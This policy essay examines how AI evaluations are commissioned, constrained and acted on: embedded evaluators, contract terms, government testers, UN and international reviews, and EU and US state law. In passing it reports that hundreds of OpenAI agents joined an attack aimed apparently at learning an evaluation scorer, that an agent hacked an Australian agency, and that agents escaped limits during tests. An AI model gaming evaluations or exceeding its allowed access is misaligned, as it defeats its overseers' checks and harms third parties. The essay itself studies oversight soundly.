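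Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to sign them. He also thinks OpenAI may be retreating from Altman's promise, since it tied the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention the promise. This seems a fair reading of the announcement. His suspicion will have been right if the 2027 assessment has the same limits, but the pilot will look like a first step if that assessment includes internal messages and lets assessors freely choose their interviews.

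The most important restriction on Transluce may be that its agreement prevents it from publishing results about internal-only models, though this has attracted less attention than other restrictions. Suppose OpenAI's tests work well on released models but miss deception in the newest internal one. Transluce could then publish only the favorable results. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but customers and governments would not know about the failure.

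### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how little an assessor can check in a short visit, even with a narrow question and good access. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the attack. OpenAI gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

They had far too much to read. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Three people reading for eight hours a day over six days would have had about seven seconds for each item. They therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgment and reliability than human researchers. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong,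 overconfident or hard to understand, and often left out key details.

Errors of this kind undermine some findings more than others. A person can confirm a message that an AI analyst points out, but a claim that no agent objected, or that nothing similar happened elsewhere, depends on the analyst having missed nothing. Findings about motive fall between these in reliability. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked and were less interested in stealing the answers. Readers can give that some weight because people checked part of the evidence, but a longer study will probably revise it.

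Assessors who have to use AI analysts can measure how often the AI is wrong. If people recheck 100 randomly chosen AI judgments and find 10 errors, the true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. The recheck might take a day or two, so it fits even in a six-day visit. It only measures errors in what the AI reported, so people also have to read some of the raw records to find what the AI left out.

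The study at Anthropic had about 138 working days of staff time, compared with 18 on-site days at OpenAI. Both studies can be called independent, but the difference in time is a better guide than that label to how far each can be relied on.

### Minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, published an open letter on 18 September, six days after Altman's promise. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions, which we can compare with the two agreements whose terms are best known:

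| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control and no reward that depends on the findings | No payment, but free tokens | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing and approves the staff |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to report disagreements | One organisation, which reported its internal disagreements | One of four organisations |
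| Public methods, terms and findings, with redactions limited in time and to critical interests | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Funding from donations | No payment for OpenAI to withdraw |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Extensive, but not unrestricted | Not comparable, according to Transluce |

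Neither agreement meets all five, and both fall furthest short on redaction and access. Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations, which would get more work if developers accepted the letter. But the signatories also ask for the terms to be public, which would let others see where an evaluator has compromised.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, thinks the Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, is much too weak. He argues that its checks on employment don't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a man leaves a developer, starts an evaluation organisation with money from a relative who has invested in that developer, and is offered a well-paid job at the developer during the evaluation.

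A contract can deal with most of this by requiring evaluators to disclose donors' holdings and barring them from joining the developer for a year or two afterwards. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer, because even an evaluator that takes no money needs the developer to invite it back, and it might not be invited after a harsh report. A developer could weaken this pressure by granting access for several years at once, or by letting somebody else choose the evaluator, as in Gujarat.

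### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) usefully distinguishes access from evidence. An assessor may see a great deal, but readers learn only from what the assessor can publish and from knowing what would have happened if the findings had been bad.

A clean report is weaker evidence when the developer can withhold findings. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer has a serious problem, and that an assessor would find such a problem 80% of the time. If the assessor always publishes what it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a problem to about 17%. If the developer can quietly keep half of the bad findings out of the report, a clean report lowers it only to about 38%, even though the assessor had the same access and did the same work.

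Letting the assessor announce that an important finding is missing restores most of a report's value, because readers can then trust a clean report that carries no such notice. Anthropic gave METR this right, and Transluce can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. An organiser who can get only one concession on publication should probably choose this one.

An assessor's findings also need to lead to changes. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines public evidence of how companies respond to outside evaluations. Such evidence will miss repairs that a company makes quietly, and a company may have already planned a change that it announces after an evaluation. Even when a company responds, an assessor may not be able to tell whether the repair worked. OpenAI responded to the safeguard problem in GPT-5.5, but AISI couldn't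 confirm that the repair worked. A contract can make the response easier to judge if it requires the developer to answer each finding in writing by a fixed date and lets the assessor test the repair.

### Questions for an assessment contract

Anyone who commissions an assessment, or has to decide how far to trust one, can put these questions to the contract:

1. What decision will the assessment inform, and can the agreed access answer the question behind it?
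2. Who chose the assessor, who pays, and what does the assessor stand to lose by publishing bad news?
3. Do the assessors, their donors or their close relatives have a financial interest in the developer or a competitor? May the assessors take a job there afterwards?
4. Does the access include unreleased models, raw reasoning and records of internal use? Who picks the samples?
5. Can the assessors speak privately to any employee who is willing, and read internal messages?
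6. How many working days do they have, how much material is there, and how will they check any analysis by AI?
7. What can the developer remove from the report, for which reasons and for how long? Can the assessors disclose that it did so, and which conclusions were affected?
8. Who outside the developer's management receives the complete version?
9. If a result is close to a threshold, who decides whether the developer has crossed it, and how do they treat the uncertainty?
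10. When must the developer respond, and can the assessors come back to test the repair?

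## Collecting the evidence for governments and the public

A good contract produces one honest report on one developer. A minister deciding whether a new model needs restrictions may receive dozens of these reports, by different assessors and about different versions, and have no time to read them. There are three jobs to do: testing the systems, summarising the tests and other research, and acting on the findings.

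It helps to have different people assess the evidence and decide how to respond to it. A hurricane centre forecasts the storm, and the mayor orders the evacuation. A mayor who also wrote the forecast would have a reason to predict better weather when an evacuation would be unpopular. But passing the evidence from one group to another takes time.

| Job | Who does it | Mandate | How often | Power |
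|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Government policy, and agreements with developers | When a developer grants access, often before release | Can publish, but can't demand a model |
| Testing | US agencies | An executive order, and agreements with developers | Up to 30 days before certain models go to their first outside users | Can ask for access and delay |
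| Summarising | The *International AI Safety Report* | Countries that met at Bletchley in 2023 | Yearly, with interim updates | None |
| Summarising | The UN's scientific panel on AI | A General Assembly resolution | Yearly, with briefs on urgent topics | None |
| Acting | The European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Whenever it has grounds | Can demand documents, test models, restrict sales and impose fines |
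| Acting | California, New York and Illinois | State laws | From 24 hours for the most urgent incidents to a year for audits | Mainly reporting and audit duties |
| Acting | The companies in the White House Accord | Their own promise | Not specified | None in law |

### Government testers

AISI is part of the UK's science ministry. It has no legal power to demand a model, which is one reason it could not check OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5. Its US counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

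CAISSI is in poor shape. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the*, from November 2026, describes a centre with no permanent head that has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, the whole budget would employ 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear this will let politicians soften the findings, while others think it could bring the centre more money and attention.

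The main US arrangement for early access comes from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed in June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies build secret tests of hacking ability. If a model scores above a secret threshold, they ask its developer for access for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it.

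All this is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance approval for a model, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). But a request from the government can be hard to refuse. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government had asked for time to assess it. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models. So the US government can get early access without a law, but a developer that refused would face no stated penalty, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats all developers the same.

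The White House is keeping more of its AI testing framework secret than it needs to. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that it finished the framework on 3 August without disclosing the document, the metrics or the starting date. It had still not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026). The questions in a hacking test should stay secret, because developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them, but those risks don't justify hiding who runs the test, how long it takes or what happens when a model crosses the threshold.

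CAISSI's chemistry benchmark, DualChem, shows that a tester can keep its questions from developers while making its method and overall results public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions about procedures that could serve good or bad purposes. Across about 30 frontier models, typical accuracy was around 50%, and the best models reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous.

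### Two scientific reviews

The *International AI Safety Report* has the support of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, according to Bengio and colleagues. Its experts make no policy recommendations. In October 2025, nine months after the first edition, its leaders published the first of their interim updates because they had decided that a yearly report could not keep up with developments in AI.

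The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and has a more formal mandate. The General Assembly created it through resolution 79/325 in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The members serve three-year terms and come from universities, companies, civil society and governments (Minkara, 2026). The panel published a preliminary report in July, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

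The two reviews treat disagreement differently. The *International AI Safety Report* can describe a dispute without resolving it, as it does on whether some skills really appear suddenly. The UN panel also has a mandate to record disagreements, but its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). No member has to endorse every point.

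A consensus rule makes the included findings more trustworthy but also keeps out new evidence that most members haven't had time to examine. A risk's absence from the UN report is therefore only weak evidence that the risk is small.

A finding can still be open to dispute after a report includes it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or pay. The panel takes the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but part of the difference may arise because the US figure covers only young workers.

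Both reviews are useful because they identify what isn't known. The UN panel can't say whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for whole economies, or how much AI raises the risk that a small group will cause a pandemic. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, but found little evidence about which ones work. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* cites the *International AI Safety Report* as saying it isn't known whether attackers or defenders have gained more from AI in cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues add that it's unclear what a model's ability to recognise tests means for its behaviour in real use.

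The UN panel does not cover military AI because the General Assembly limited it to non-military matters. Governments therefore cannot infer how much is known about autonomous weapons from the panel's omission of them.

McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel's work can be purely scientific. He argues that what counts as an opportunity is a political question, and that the panel warns about the power of a few companies while supporting a rapid spread of AI that would depend on their investment. He is right that choosing the questions involves values, but his objection applies more strongly to the panel's advice on development than to its account of what AI systems can do, which other researchers can check against test results.

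Neither review can order a test. The UN panel notes that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. When CAISSI stops publishing, the reviewers lose evidence too.

### Who can act on a finding

The EU's rules give officials more power than any others in force in December 2026. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these are not enough or it is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who can ask for access to the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

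The Act also lets a panel of independent experts send the Commission a formal alert about a model, which the Commission can use as grounds for an evaluation. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it is less clear how far it applies to models that developers use only internally. One of the models in the July attack on Hugging Face was unreleased.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue,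 though a false report could also damage its reputation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and an office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. Illinois requires an annual audit. California has laws on AI auditors, which matter because the quality of an audit depends on the auditor.

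The White House Accord covers some of the same issues but has no legal force. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). The Associated Press pointed out that by early November the administration had not said how it would check that the companies were keeping their promises. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

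ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that US agencies issued for developers to follow after AI agents break out of their limits during training or tests. They include notifying the government and confirming that the agents are contained before work resumes.

### How old the evidence gets

A yearly report is older than it looks. Suppose the authors stop collecting evidence three months before they publish. On publication day, the newest evidence is three months old, and just before the next edition it is 15 months old. The table shows how much the longest time horizon would grow over that period at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and at the older one of seven. (The gaps before publication are assumptions.)

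| Publication cycle | Gap before publication | Greatest age of the newest evidence | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 3 months | 15 months | 18 times | 4.4 times |
| Every six months | 2 months | 8 months | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Every three months | 1 month | 4 months | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

Sarma and colleagues conclude that if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, yearly assessments will be too slow to inform decisions. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news aggregator, carried a report that the UK's institute had warned that monitoring was advancing too slowly to keep up with the models.

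Some findings go out of date more slowly. The UN panel's estimate that the US has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI computing clusters will probably still be roughly right next year, and evidence about employment takes years to collect. A yearly report suits these subjects, but capability scores need updates every few months.

The UN panel has shown that it can work faster. On 21 September it published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, about ten weeks after the attack and less than four weeks after METR's account of it. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do, and does not predict a severe loss of control. The panel released it unedited so that it would be ready for a meeting of world leaders. But the panel had no way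 of knowing that another OpenAI model had gained limited internet access the day before the release.

Car safety agencies have an easier job than governments testing AI, because a crash-test result remains useful for as long as the manufacturer sells that design. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and began giving customers GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 56 days later. A 30-day government test would take up more than half of that interval, so the government has to start testing while the developer is still training the model or accept a shorter test.

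An annual audit like the one in Illinois has to deal with the same pace of change. It can work well for things that change slowly, such as whether staff report incidents and who can stop a release. If the auditor also certifies that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, customers may rely on that statement long after the developer has replaced the model.

Any capability result published for the public should name the version tested and give an expiry date, so that readers who don't understand the benchmark can still tell when the result is out of date. A notice might read: "The version on sale on 1 December completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. We did not test what it could do with a person's help. This result expires on 1 March."

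### A permanent public testing capacity

Sarma and colleagues propose steady funding for organisations outside the AI companies that keep writing new tests, hold some back from developers and track how systems do on real tasks. New questions might appear every month, or a program might generate them during the test. Leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years, so a government that buys one good test will soon need another. (RAND, which published the proposal, is among the organisations it names as doing this work, so it could benefit from the funding.)

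The amount of work depends on how long each test lasts:

new tests per year = areas covered / life of a test in years

A public body that kept one current test in each of ten areas, such as hacking, biology and persuasion, would need five new tests a year if each lasted two years. Some tests stop being useful much sooner, as is happening with ARC-AGI-3. If every test lasted only six months, the body would need 20 new ones a year, and if each also took six months to build, it would always have ten in development.

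At an illustrative $1 million per test, not counting the cost of running it, this comes to $5 million a year in the slow case and $20 million in the fast one. The fast case would take twice CAISI's whole budget but about a quarter of AISI's. A body with $100 million a year would pay for itself with 13 assessments a year like the one in the earlier example, each saving an expected $8 million, provided its findings went to officials with the power to respond.

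Secrecy is harder to deal with than cost. When a test is hidden from developers, outsiders can't find its mistakes, and FrontierMath shows how common such mistakes can be. A public body could have a second team check the questions in private, then publish each test after retiring it, so that outsiders could at least see how good the old tests were. Some questions about weapons would have to stay secret for longer.

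The Federation of American Scientists wants government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to serve as the second team and assess the NSA's standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the agencies whose work they would check, so this would protect the tests better against industry than against the government. After the reports about CAISSI, protection against the government seems just as necessary.

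Industry can gain influence over tests through ownership as well as through salaries. Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark with CAISSI, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale in 2025. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the benchmark, but a government should know who owns the firms that write its tests, and should not let a developer's affiliate have the only copy of the answers.

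Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing would have if companies hire their own evaluators. One good answer is for government to check the evaluators. Suppose a public body retests a random fifth of all private assessments. If an auditor softens the results for ten clients, the public body has about an 89% chance of retesting at least one of them. The retest might still miss the problem, but the auditor couldn't count on that. A small institute could do this even if it couldn't test every model itself.

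A national body mainly helps its own government. The UN panel reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. These countries still face the risks. *AISN #82*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Australia's prime minister announced in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked into an Australian government agency in June. It also describes an open letter in which more than 20 countries asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" to govern AI. Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI. The US and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but it doesn't include other countries.

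Creating an international institution that only ran tests and shared the results would be a smaller step than creating one that governed AI, but it would still need American developers to give it access to their models. Some useful testing requires no permission. The UN panel found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. In Tigrinya, spoken by millions of people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A hospital in Ethiopia could find such errors with an ordinary account and a few bilingual nurses. But it would have to rely on the developer, or on one of the few governments with early access, to find out whether an unreleased model can break into its computers.
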